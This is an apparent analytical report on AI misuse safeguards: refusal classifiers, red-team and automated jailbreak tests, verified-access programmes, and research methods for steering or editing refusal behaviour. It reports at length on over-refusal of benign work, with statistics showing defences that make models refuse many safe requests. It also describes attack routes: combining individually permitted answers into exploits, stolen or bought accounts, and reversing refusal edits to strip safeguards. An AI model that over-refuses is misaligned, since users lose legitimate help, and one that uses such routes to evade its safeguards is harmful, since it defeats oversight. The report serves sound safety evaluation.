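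Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, but it is unclear whether this means wider than Fable 5's or only wider than Opus 5's. If it is wider than Fable 5's, the fall in false positives on defensive work cannot have come from shrinking the margin, which makes it more likely that the classifiers became better at distinguishing that work from misuse.

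### Recall and resistance to attack

For this update, Anthropic also tested how well the safeguards caught harmful requests in the prohibited and high-risk tiers, and Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score. The classifiers could still miss some requests. If a classifier catches all *n* examples in a random sample, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 300 examples, for instance, it could still miss about 1% of similar requests. A test on which classifiers already reach the maximum score also cannot detect a small decline from one classifier to the next.

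Anthropic's automated attack test is more informative. An AI attacker gets up to 400 calls to the protected model, learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point and retry. Each task has a definite harmful goal, such as carrying out a ransomware attack in an isolated test environment, and software checks whether the attacker achieved it. Anthropic ran the test eight times on each model and found them about equally robust, with the attacker succeeding about 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1 and about 4.6% against Fable 5.

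Together with the defensive coding test, this result is the best evidence in the series that a change improved the tradeoff. Fable 5.1 blocked less benign work and resisted attacks about as well. Neither result comes from reclassifying forbidden requests as allowed, since the defensive tasks were benign under both policies and the attacks were harmful under both. Fable 5.1 is also the more capable model, so an attacker who got past its safeguards should have been more likely to succeed. The similar success rates therefore suggest that the safeguards did not weaken overall.

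Outside testers found little that an attacker could use:

| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that could serve as a weapon |
| Gray Swan, code with known flaws | Automated attacks on 24 scenarios | The model found flaws, as the policy allows, but wrote no working exploits |
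| Gray Swan, requests for information | Automated attacks using 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to two dual-use questions and no harmful ones |

The 74 hours are few compared with the more than 1,000 hours of the bug bounty for Fable 5. The results are consistent with strong safeguards, but a longer attack could find a weakness.

Trajectory Labs' testers reported 11 possible failures. On review, Anthropic found that one was work the policy permits. In the other ten, the testers used only answers to requests that the policy allows individually. Six of these attempts produced no working exploit, and the other four succeeded only with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well unaided, but it does not report testing this.

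Recall counts only requests that break the policy, so better recall would not have prevented these four exploits. Allowing more defensive work gives an attacker more permitted material to combine, so a policy change can raise the risk even when measured recall stays at 100%.

### How Anthropic grades a jailbreak

Anthropic says its testing has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The term comes from a scale that Anthropic drafted with industry partners after the export controls. The scale runs from 0 (findings that give an attacker nothing new) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

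The claim therefore doesn't rule out serious jailbreaks below the top level. A jailbreak's rating also depends on what other tools can do. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found it at the time, the jailbreak would rate as serious. Today every scanner can detect Log4Shell, so the same answer would score 0.

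As public tools improve, blocking a model from doing what those tools can already do prevents less harm but hinders defenders just as much. A developer could therefore reasonably allow more requests over time, even if its classifiers never became more accurate. However, if every company compares its model with the others, each can justify a looser policy by pointing to what its competitors have released.

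### Fable 5.2 and the comparison of the percentages

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. That count, too, may include requests that the safeguards were meant to block.

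The table compares the three reported reductions.

| Change | What fell | Baseline | Evidence on misuse prevention | Likely source of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August, biology | Fallbacks, by 85% | Fable 5 at launch | A statement that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research | Better discrimination and a smaller margin, in unknown shares, and possibly a narrower policy |
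| September, cybersecurity | Interventions per Claude Code session, by about 60% | Fable 5's previous safeguards | Maximum recall on Anthropic's test, and robustness similar to Fable 5's | A narrower policy and fewer false positives |
| November, Fable 5.2 | Blocked requests, by 55% | Probably Fable 5.1 | A statement that protection is as strong as before | Unclear |

The last two figures measure different things, since the September figure is an average per session in one programming tool and the November figure counts requests in early tests. If they were comparable, 0.40 × 0.45 = 18% of the original blocks would remain, a fall of 82%. The actual combined fall for any particular user could be much larger or smaller.

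Access rules may also affect future comparisons. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company recently expanded the programmes through which security and biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos. If those organisations send their sensitive work to Mythos instead of Fable, Fable's block rate on live traffic will fall even if its classifiers stay the same.

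Risk can rise as a model improves even if its safeguards stay equally strong, because each harmful request they miss can give an attacker more help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology tasks. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz considers the overall improvement modest and agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not reached the next risk threshold.

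If a model gets *N* harmful requests, its safeguards have a recall of *s*, and each miss does an average amount of harm *h*, the expected harm is

*N* × (1 − *s*) × *h*.

If *h* doubles, the share of missed requests has to halve to keep expected harm the same. For example, a safeguard with 95% recall would have to reach 97.5%. Part of any improvement in a classifier's accuracy may therefore have to go towards catching more misuse, which leaves less for reducing false positives.

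## Verified access for security and biology professionals

Under verified access, a developer checks the identity and purpose of a user or organisation, then loosens the safeguards that get in the way of their work. These checks give the developer information that the request does not contain. A penetration tester and an intruder can send identical requests, which even a more accurate classifier could not distinguish. OpenAI and Anthropic both run verified access programmes for cybersecurity and for biology.

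### How vetting changes the odds

Suppose 100,000 people ask a model to write code that exploits a known flaw in a web server. Of these, 99,000 are defenders who want to test their own servers and 1,000 are attackers. The developer adds a check that 80% of the defenders pass. A few attackers also pass, using false or stolen credentials.

| Who gets an answer | Defenders | Attackers | Share of answers that go to attackers |
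|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Approved users, if 2% of attackers pass | 79,200 | 20 | 0.025% |
| Approved users, if 20% of attackers pass | 79,200 | 200 | 0.25% |

Vetting multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by

share of attackers who pass / share of legitimate users who pass.

With the stricter check, that is 0.02 / 0.80, or 1/40, and the odds fall from 1 to 99 to 1 to 3,960.

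Whether the developer should answer also depends on the stakes. If it answers everyone, it helps 99 defenders for each attacker, so answering does more good than harm only if the harm from one attacker is less than 99 times the benefit to one defender. If it answers only approved users, the limit rises to 3,960 times. Help with an exploit for a known flaw might fall below that limit, while help with a dangerous pathogen might not. The case for giving vetted users some dual-use help is therefore stronger than the case for removing every safeguard.

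The comparison also depends on what the developer did before. If the developer used to block everyone, the stricter check gives help to 79,200 defenders but lets in 20 attackers. If the developer used to answer everyone, the check keeps out 980 attackers but leaves 19,800 defenders without help.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. It later added higher tiers for people who do more to prove that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber with the expansion, a model that refuses legitimate security work less often. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that the model can analyse compiled software for malware and vulnerabilities without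 the source code.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* sets out the process for an individual:

1. The applicant submits a government ID through Persona, a company that verifies identities.
2. OpenAI considers the result along with other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device.
3. OpenAI decides what level of cybersecurity help the person may use.
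4. Since 1 September 2026, the member has had to turn on extra account security and log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. Members who don't do this keep ChatGPT but return to the standard level of access.

The ID check connects an account to a real person when they join, and the passkey makes it harder for someone else to take over the account later, but neither controls what the approved person does with the answers.

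Companies apply separately. By late November 2026 OpenAI was calling this route Daybreak, and it asked applicants to identify their organisation, describe their professional use and disclose any work for a government. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these measures will not prevent all misuse and says they work alongside the company's existing cybersecurity safeguards.

OpenAI's contract requires most customers to cover third parties' claims if someone uses the customer's approved credentials in breach of the programme's terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. This gives companies a strong financial reason to protect their accounts, although a small firm may find the risk harder to accept than a large one.

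OpenAI's biology counterpart, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is more selective. It is for certain institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, and they request an application through their account representative. OpenAI reviews their governance, biosafety and security controls, and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block help with weaponisation and other acute risks, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

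### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's programme began with a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* distinguished work that users could do once approved, such as exploiting vulnerabilities for defensive purposes, from prohibited work, such as developing ransomware. A separate programme, Project Glasswing, gave Claude Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software.

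After running both for six months, Anthropic reorganised access into three tiers, which it announced on 6 October in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). All three now include Mythos. The table follows the version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) current in early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
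| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The requirements are much heavier for a penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access:

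1. An administrator applies once for the whole organisation and gives its legal name, address and registration number.
2. The firm proves its expertise, for example with a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability.
3. It attests to security controls that include background checks, company-controlled devices and logins that resist phishing.
4. Anthropic reviews the application. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier in the meantime.
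5. After approval, the administrator assigns access to members of the named testing team. If the firm exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, every workspace there loses access until the number comes back down.
6. The firm applies again for permission to use the model on behalf of clients.

Penetration testing firms need the last step because they mostly work for clients, and the initial approval covers only a firm's own systems and independent research. Each service a firm offers to clients needs its own approval. The firm's staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client may receive only the finished work. Companies cannot yet apply for approval to sell security tools that let users prompt the model directly.

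Some blocks remain in every tier. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval for cybersecurity work does not lift the biology safeguards. Allowed work can still trigger a block by mistake, as Anthropic warned one applicant in an email published by Fintable (2026). Verified users can report a suspected false positive through a form provided in the email and have a person review the block.

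### Monitoring and data retention

Anthropic requires participants to let it retain data so it can look for misuse, and by default people may review what its automated systems flag. These conditions discourage customers with strict confidentiality rules. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form excluded organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic does not keep their traffic.

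Anthropic has since relaxed the retention rule. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can now join the programme and use its models internally without retention. Anthropic is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which store the data in cloud systems that the customer controls. Anthropic said when it released Fable 5.1 that the customer, not Anthropic, carries out any human review by default.

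The new arrangement should still help a company discover that someone has stolen an employee's account. It offers less protection if the company itself is misusing the model, because the reviewers work for that company. Catching the misuse then depends more on automated detection.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Biologists had to wait longer for access. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published on 27 August 2026, announced discounted plans for laboratories whose lead researcher Anthropic had verified as holding an academic post. Biologists and chemists on those plans still had no access to the strongest biology capabilities, and could use only Opus models for the research that Fable's classifiers blocked.

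Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. When Mythos 5.1 was released on 1 September, trusted access to the model was limited to a set of US organisations. Anthropic has since invited life sciences organisations to apply. Approved organisations can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for internal research and development, with safeguards that permit more biology work. The other safeguards remain in place.

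Verified access for biology professionals could restore much of the help that the public classifiers block. For example, a vaccine developer could ask about growing a virus without the request falling back to Opus. But approving the wrong organisation could do much more harm than in most cybersecurity cases, which helps explain why access in biology has expanded more slowly.

### Trust signals for ordinary accounts

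Developers can also use weaker evidence about people who never apply for verified access. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the company considers "a range of account trust signals" to reduce mistaken blocks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. It does not name the signals or say how much difference they make. OpenAI, conversely, applies stricter settings to accounts it judges to be high-risk.

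Using an account's record to judge risk can, in principle, extend the benefit of vetting to many more people. Suppose a developer blocks requests that have more than a 1% chance of being harmful, and a request has a 2% chance based on its text alone. If the account's record reduces the odds by a factor of four, the chance falls to about 0.5% and the user gets an answer.

However, a secret score is harder to challenge than a formal decision. A new customer may have too little history to earn trust, and a patient attacker can build up a harmless record or buy an old account. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its biology classifiers block before the model answers. This is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards by making repeated attempts more expensive, but legitimate biologists who are blocked by mistake are charged too.

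### Delay and exclusion

The published waiting times are short for defenders and longer for people doing offensive work. Anthropic aims to grant Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has made it take longer. Approved customers who use Mythos through some cloud providers wait about five more business days for it. A firm responding to an attack may not be able to wait that long. Organisations can avoid some of the delay by applying before they need access, but an independent researcher who comes across an unusual flaw may have had no reason to apply earlier.

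Anthropic also restricts individuals to Defense Access, however strong their evidence, so a skilled freelancer who develops exploits can get the Red Team tier only by working through an organisation. Small firms can qualify without a major accreditation, but they need at least two testers with offensive security certificates, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work.

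Foreign applicants may face further obstacles. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the applicant's access or force the applicant to hand it over. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, though it says it is working to make more organisations eligible, including some abroad. These rules address a real risk, since a verified employee may have to obey a government that wants the capability, but they also leave some legitimate defenders with weaker tools because of where they work.

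Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, but OpenAI did not give one user that option. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, the user described passing Persona's identity check but failing verification. Support staff replied that they could not explain or override the result and that the programme did not allow retries or appeals. The user said that the lack of trusted access was the only thing stopping them from switching from Claude Code to a larger OpenAI plan. This is one person's account, but it shows how a developer can lose a sale by mistakenly refusing an applicant.

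Anthropic says people it turns away can still use its public models for secure coding, code review and fixing known flaws. That meets the needs of many programmers, but it helps penetration testers less because the public safeguards block their main work.

### Stolen accounts and disguised purposes

Vetting gives attackers a reason to take over or buy an approved account instead of applying for one. Both companies have responded by tightening login requirements. From 15 December 2026, even Anthropic's Defense Access will require logins that resist phishing. It will also stop allowing long-lived API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, so a stolen key will stop working sooner. Limits on team size and the ban on unapproved services should also make reselling access harder, although an insider can still copy answers and pass them on.

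Large-scale fraud is a realistic concern. Anthropic reports that companies trying to copy its models through distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers, often use thousands of fake accounts. An identity check makes each fake account more expensive, so it works best against this kind of bulk abuse. It is much weaker against a well-funded group that needs only one account.

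A group seeking to misuse a model could have genuine credentials. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. A state could supply a registered laboratory, qualified staff and a plausible project. Checking names and certificates would confirm that the laboratory exists but would not reveal what its staff intend to do.

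ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes a difficult case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. Someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The project would have altered the virus's ability to spread and evade immunity. Anthropic blocked the request, but acknowledged that such research could lead to better vaccines and treatments as well as a more dangerous virus.

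A grant application is a very conventional form of scientific request, and this one may have been sincere. To approve the work, a developer would need to know more than the applicant's identity, including who oversees the laboratory and what happens to the results. OpenAI's review of governance and biosafety controls is designed to gather some of this information, but it relies partly on what the institution chooses to disclose.

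### Evidence of restored use and misuse

The companies' programme pages give rules and waiting times but no enrolment totals. The limits of 75 and 25 users apply to each organisation, so they do not show how large the programme is. Anthropic mentions high demand, which suggests that many teams want Red Team Access, but does not say how many have it.

Some participants report that approval works. Cycode, a software security company, announced that joining Anthropic's programme had given it Claude's full dual-use capabilities for its work. Cycode has a commercial interest in saying so, and it did not publish a comparison of blocked requests or completed tasks before and after joining.

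The evidence on misuse is indirect. Anthropic's threat report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 by actors including spyware vendors and state-sponsored propaganda groups. Apart from one distillation campaign, none of the published cases involved Fable or Mythos models. This is consistent with vetting having kept attackers from using Mythos. But Anthropic published only the most notable cases it had detected, and the period ended before Anthropic opened Mythos to the wider Cyber Verification Program in October.

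Anthropic is well placed to measure the benefit because many teams use Defense Access while they wait for Red Team Access. It could compare how often the same team's authorised work gets blocked before and after the upgrade. Measuring the harm would be harder because approved attackers may be rare and would try to look like legitimate users. Independent testers could submit fraudulent applications to estimate how many get through, a figure that made a tenfold difference in the web server example.

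## Methods tested on open-weight models

Most evidence about commercial safeguards comes from the companies that run them, and it often covers only one side of the tradeoff. For example, Anthropic reported 85% fewer biology blocks on Fable 5 but did not publish the new classifier's recall. Outsiders can change how an open-weight model refuses, test it on harmful and benign requests at many settings, and publish both sets of results.

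Results at several settings also let readers check whether a new method narrows the tradeoff or only moves along it. Suppose a strict version of a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 40% of benign ones, while a lenient version refuses 50% and 10%. A developer who sends each request to one of the two at random, with equal probability, will refuse 70% of harmful requests and 25% of benign ones on average. A new method has to do better than this to narrow the tradeoff.

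### Steering along a refusal direction

Steering changes a model's activations, the internal numbers that probes read, while the model is running. Researchers first run some prompts that the model should refuse and some that it should answer. They average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a refusal direction, *r*, which they add to the activations *x* at a chosen layer as the model writes:

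*x*′ = *x* + *αr*

A larger *α* makes refusal more likely. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so a developer can adjust its strength or switch it off at any time.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 such directions for each of three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some came from prompts about crime or hate speech, and others from prompts that a model should decline for reasons unrelated to safety, such as missing information. The directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

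Steering along these directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. The researchers used 200 test prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model handled exactly half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones correctly. Steering Gemma 2 along the crime direction made it refuse all 200, so its accuracy stayed at 50%. Across all 33 combinations of model and direction, accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%. The direction mainly affected how the models worded their refusals. One direction made them stress that they were not human, while others made them mention harm or illegality.

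Most of these results come from steering strengths at which the models refused nearly everything, so accuracy had to be close to 50% whatever the direction. But the few weaker effects fit the same pattern. Llama 3 refused 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of benign ones when steered along the direction for incomplete requests. Steering of this kind changes how often a model refuses but does not make it better at distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones.

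### Adjusting the refusal vector

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, tried to make steering more selective. Their method starts with a refusal vector and adjusts it in small steps to reduce

‖*z*(harmful) − *z*ᵣ(harmful)‖² + *λ*‖*z*(benign) − *z*₀(benign)‖².

Here *z* stands for the activations a few layers after the adjusted vector enters the model, *z*ᵣ for the activations that the original refusal vector produces, and *z*₀ for the activations of the unsteered model. The adjusted vector should therefore act like the original on harmful prompts and have no effect on benign ones. The weight *λ* balances these two aims. The vector keeps its original length, so the method cannot succeed just by weakening it.

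| Model | Benign prompts answered in full | Benign prompts answered at least in part | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3% | 95.3% | 32.5% |
| with refusal vector | 38.4% | 88.4% | 14.1% |
| with OPIUM | 61.3% | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 56.6% | 25.3% |
| with refusal vector | 39.0% | 51.9% | 15.3% |
| with OPIUM | 41.0% | 54.1% | 20.3% |

On Llama, OPIUM did no better than random mixing. If a developer sent a random half of the requests to the unsteered model and the rest to the version with the refusal vector, the two models together would answer about 41% of benign prompts in full and 20.3% of harmful ones, almost exactly what OPIUM achieved.

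On Qwen, OPIUM lost nearly three quarters of the safety gain from the refusal vector. The model still answered more benign prompts in full, and fewer harmful ones, than it did without steering, which would narrow the tradeoff if the result holds. Each of these two improvements was 16 prompts out of about 320, and outright refusals of benign prompts rose slightly, from 4.7% to 5.7%. The researchers also adjusted the vector using other prompts from the same over-refusal test, so it may work less well outside that test.

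Steering for an unrelated purpose can weaken a model's safeguards too. When Aravindan and colleagues steered Qwen to be more willing to accept correction or shutdown, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 28.7% to 45.0%. The OPIUM method reduced that share to between 26.6% and 34.1%, depending on which later layer it used for comparison. The researchers had no principled way to choose that layer in advance.

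### Training on matched pairs

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with the aim of making it refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election, as a civics tutor would need to.

Training on refusals alone made the model safer but much less helpful, so it did not narrow the tradeoff. The researchers had the model write refusals to about 40,000 harmful political prompts, then trained it on those refusals. Its refusal rate on such prompts rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and its unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of the safe questions in XSTest, up from 2%, a problem that tests using only harmful prompts would have missed.

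For each harmful prompt, the researchers then used a generator to write a matched pair of new prompts on the same topic, one harmful and one benign. For instance, a request for messages to frighten a particular group out of voting could be paired with a question about voter registration. Training teaches the model to refuse the harmful prompts. On the benign prompts, it penalises any departure from the original model's answer probabilities, which helps preserve the original behaviour.

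In the main comparison, the researchers added about 5,000 of the benign prompts to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 other pairs of benign and harmful prompts. Refusal of the benign prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusal of the harmful prompts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model refused 443 fewer benign prompts and 64 fewer harmful ones.

Harm prevention got slightly worse, but the result is still far better than a looser threshold would be likely to achieve. If the earlier model had answered a random 4.5% of the prompts it refused, its refusal rate on harmful prompts would have fallen to the same 87.7%, but its over-refusal rate would have fallen only to about 31.4%. The pairs therefore appear to have improved the tradeoff itself, while also making the model a little more permissive. Harmful prompts that got through rose by half, from 125 to 189, which may be acceptable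 for political persuasion but probably not for help with a pathogen.

The gain may be smaller on questions that people write, because the test pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs and the researchers had not finished checking for near-duplicates.

The source of the benign answers also affected the results. In another comparison, the researchers replaced answers from an outside dataset with the model's own, checked by a classifier. XSTest over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but unsafe answers on the general tests rose modestly.

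### Why correct labels can still cause over-refusal

The gradient measurements by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that training on harmful prompts can also push a model towards refusing harmless look-alikes. A formula in their paper shows when this happens. For a look-alike, let *m* be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. A small training step on harmful prompts changes *m* by approximately

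*η*(*g*ᵣ − *g*ₕ) · *ḡ*,

where *η* is the step size, *ḡ* is the average gradient from the harmful prompts, and *g*ᵣ and *g*ₕ are the gradients that would teach the model to refuse or answer the look-alike. The step makes refusal more likely when *ḡ* overlaps more with *g*ᵣ than with *g*ₕ. Correctly labelled look-alikes push the other way, but the harmful examples can outweigh them.

Chen and colleagues based a training method, GOAL, on this explanation. GOAL removes the part of each look-alike's gradient that lies along the main directions of the harmful gradients. It also trains the model to keep its activations for look-alikes separate from those for harmful prompts. The training set has only 500 examples, 100 of them look-alikes.

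| Model | Training | Look-alikes answered (hard subset of OR-Bench) | Safety score (JailbreakBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None added | 26.5% | 96% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 96% |
| | GOAL | 77.0% | 96% |
| Gemma-7B | None added | 62.3% | 90% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.1% | 96% |
| | GOAL | 70.1% | 97% |

GOAL made Gemma both safer and less prone to over-refusal. For Llama, it greatly reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety, although its score on a second group of safety tests fell from 99.8% to 98.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples produced almost four fifths of Llama's gain, so most of that improvement came from the data. GOAL leaves the harmful gradients unchanged, so they still push the model towards refusal, and the method's success is only indirect evidence for the explanation.

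### Editing selected parameters

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, changed a small part of the model permanently, in three steps:

1. They ran harmful prompts followed by the opening words of either a refusal or a willing answer, and measured which internal channels contributed most to the difference.
2. They trained two copies of the model, one to refuse and one to comply, changing only the parameters attached to those channels. These made up less than 5% of the model.
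3. They subtracted the complying copy's parameters from the refusing copy's and added a multiple of the difference to the original model.

The edited model needs no extra computing power to run. The researchers tested six models on prompts about crime, hate, health, legal advice and sexual content. The edit was far more selective than plain steering. Gemma-3-4B refused 90.2% of crime prompts and 68.0% of benign ones with steering, compared with 90.8% and 2.8% with the edit.

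Kasliwal and colleagues also compared the best result each method achieved while refusing no more than 10% of benign prompts. Their edit refused 92.8% of harmful prompts and 3.0% of benign ones. The next-best method, which edited the same type of parameter without first selecting channels, refused 89.0% of harmful prompts and 4.4% of benign ones. However, these figures come from different models, and the comparison omits a version that edits parameters throughout the network, which the researchers tested separately on Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the highest harmful refusal rate they published for each method on that model within the 10% limit, with the share of benign prompts refused in brackets.

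| Category | Selective edit | Edit throughout the network |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 90.8% (2.8%) | 96.0% (7.8%) |
| Hate | 91.0% (1.2%) | 96.8% (4.2%) |
| Sexual content | 88.2% (6.4%) | 83.0% (3.6%) |
| Health | 53.0% (6.0%) | 47.2% (4.2%) |
| Legal advice | None within the limit | 23.8% (3.2%) |

Neither method is clearly ahead. The selective edit improves the tradeoff compared with plain steering, but these results do not show that selecting the channels improves it more than editing the whole network. The selective edit also does worse than some versions of steering. On legal prompts, Gemma-3-12B refused 47.4% of harmful prompts and 2.2% of benign ones with conditional steering, which acts only when a detector flags the prompt. With the selective edit, it refused 36.2% of harmful prompts and 11.8% of benign ones.

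The benign test was easy, too. One example asks for three adjectives that describe a day, which does not resemble a dangerous request. A model that rarely refuses such prompts may still refuse harmless ones that look dangerous. Most developers would also want a model to answer some of the "harmful" prompts, such as a request for three words about feeling unwell.

The edits also affected behavior outside their categories. After the crime edit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 90% of the health prompts in another test, up from 50%, though that test has only about ten such prompts. The sexual-content edit lowered the same model's instruction-following score from 73.9% to 65.4%, a loss of helpfulness that refusal rates do not measure.

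### The same defence on different models

A result on one open-weight model may not carry over to another. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang and colleagues tested Self-Defend on the safe and unsafe questions in XSTest. Self-Defend has the model examine a request before answering it.

| Model | Unsafe questions answered, without and with Self-Defend | Safe questions fully refused, without and with Self-Defend |
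|---|---|---|
| Llama | 7.5%, 1.5% | 4.8%, 17.2% |
| DeepSeek | 18.1%, 8.5% | 6.8%, 21.6% |
| Phi | 31.5%, 2.0% | 0.8%, 34.4% |
| Qwen | 15.0%, 0.5% | 8.0%, 52.4% |
| Gemma | 11.1%, 0.0% | 6.4%, 53.2% |
| Mistral | 28.0%, 1.0% | 0.4%, 80.8% |

The defence made every model safer, but it also made every model refuse more safe questions. The size of this tradeoff varied widely between models. Llama and Mistral ended up answering similar shares of unsafe questions, but Mistral refused nearly five times as many safe ones.

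PriorityGoal, which adds safety instructions to the prompt, made DeepSeek safer but Llama less safe. The share of unsafe questions that DeepSeek answered fell from 18.1% to 7.5%, but the share of safe questions it refused rose from 6.8% to 20.9%. Llama answered 25.6% of unsafe questions, up from 7.5%, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 81% to 8%.

### Model size, graders and attackers

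All the models in these experiments were small, with at most about 16 billion parameters, and some were several years old. Joad and colleagues warn that refusal may work differently in much larger models, where the directions they studied could have more independent effects.

Automatic graders produced nearly all the scores. López-Ávila and colleagues used the WildGuard classifier both to select training answers and to measure refusals afterwards, so the model may partly have learned to score well on that classifier. Kasliwal and colleagues limited each answer to 50 tokens, so their graders would have missed any help that came after a cautious opening.

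Few of the tests included attempts to defeat the method. Aravindan and colleagues used direct harmful requests, and Zhang and colleagues used plain unsafe questions. Kasliwal and colleagues tested existing jailbreaks but left attacks designed for the edited model to future work. On one set of jailbreaks, the crime edit raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 32.0% to 83.8%.

The same techniques can remove safeguards. When Joad and colleagues reversed their intervention, the three models stopped refusing 69.5% to 87.1% of the harmful prompts they had previously refused. Kasliwal and colleagues plan to release their strengthened models publicly but vet anyone who requests the files that would make the edit easiest to reverse.

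## Refusal rates compared across models and versions

Outsiders can compare commercial models by sending them the same prompts and counting the refusals. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models with RefusalBench, a set of 141 protein-design requests. Developers compare successive versions of their own models by publishing how often each version refuses benign requests and how often it responds harmlessly to harmful ones. Both rates depend heavily on the prompts in the test and on which safeguards are active.

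### One task with three targets

RefusalBench consists of 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in a set describe the same task, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, but each names a different target:

- **Benign:** a human protein with no biosecurity flag. In one set this is EGFR, a common target of cancer drugs.
- **Borderline:** a protein from an organism that requires a high-security laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. The same set uses a tuberculosis protein.
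- **Dual-use:** a protein from an organism under the strictest US controls or laboratory precautions, or one that a standard protein database labels as a toxin. Here it is a toxin from *Staphylococcus* bacteria.

The task is the same in each tier, so any difference in refusals should come from the target. The control is imperfect because the published dual-use example calls the toxin a "select agent", the US legal term for a controlled pathogen or toxin. A safeguard could distinguish that prompt from the benign one by detecting the label.

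The researchers sent each prompt to each model five times, with a short system prompt to act as a helpful biology research assistant. AI judges sorted the responses into full answers, partial answers, indirect refusals, direct refusals and responses with no usable content. The main results count direct and indirect refusals.

A separate set of 15 prompts contains explicit requests for harmful results, with no medical or defensive purpose. Weidener and colleagues expect a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of these, and eight of the 19 models met that threshold. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 each refused only one of 75 attempts.

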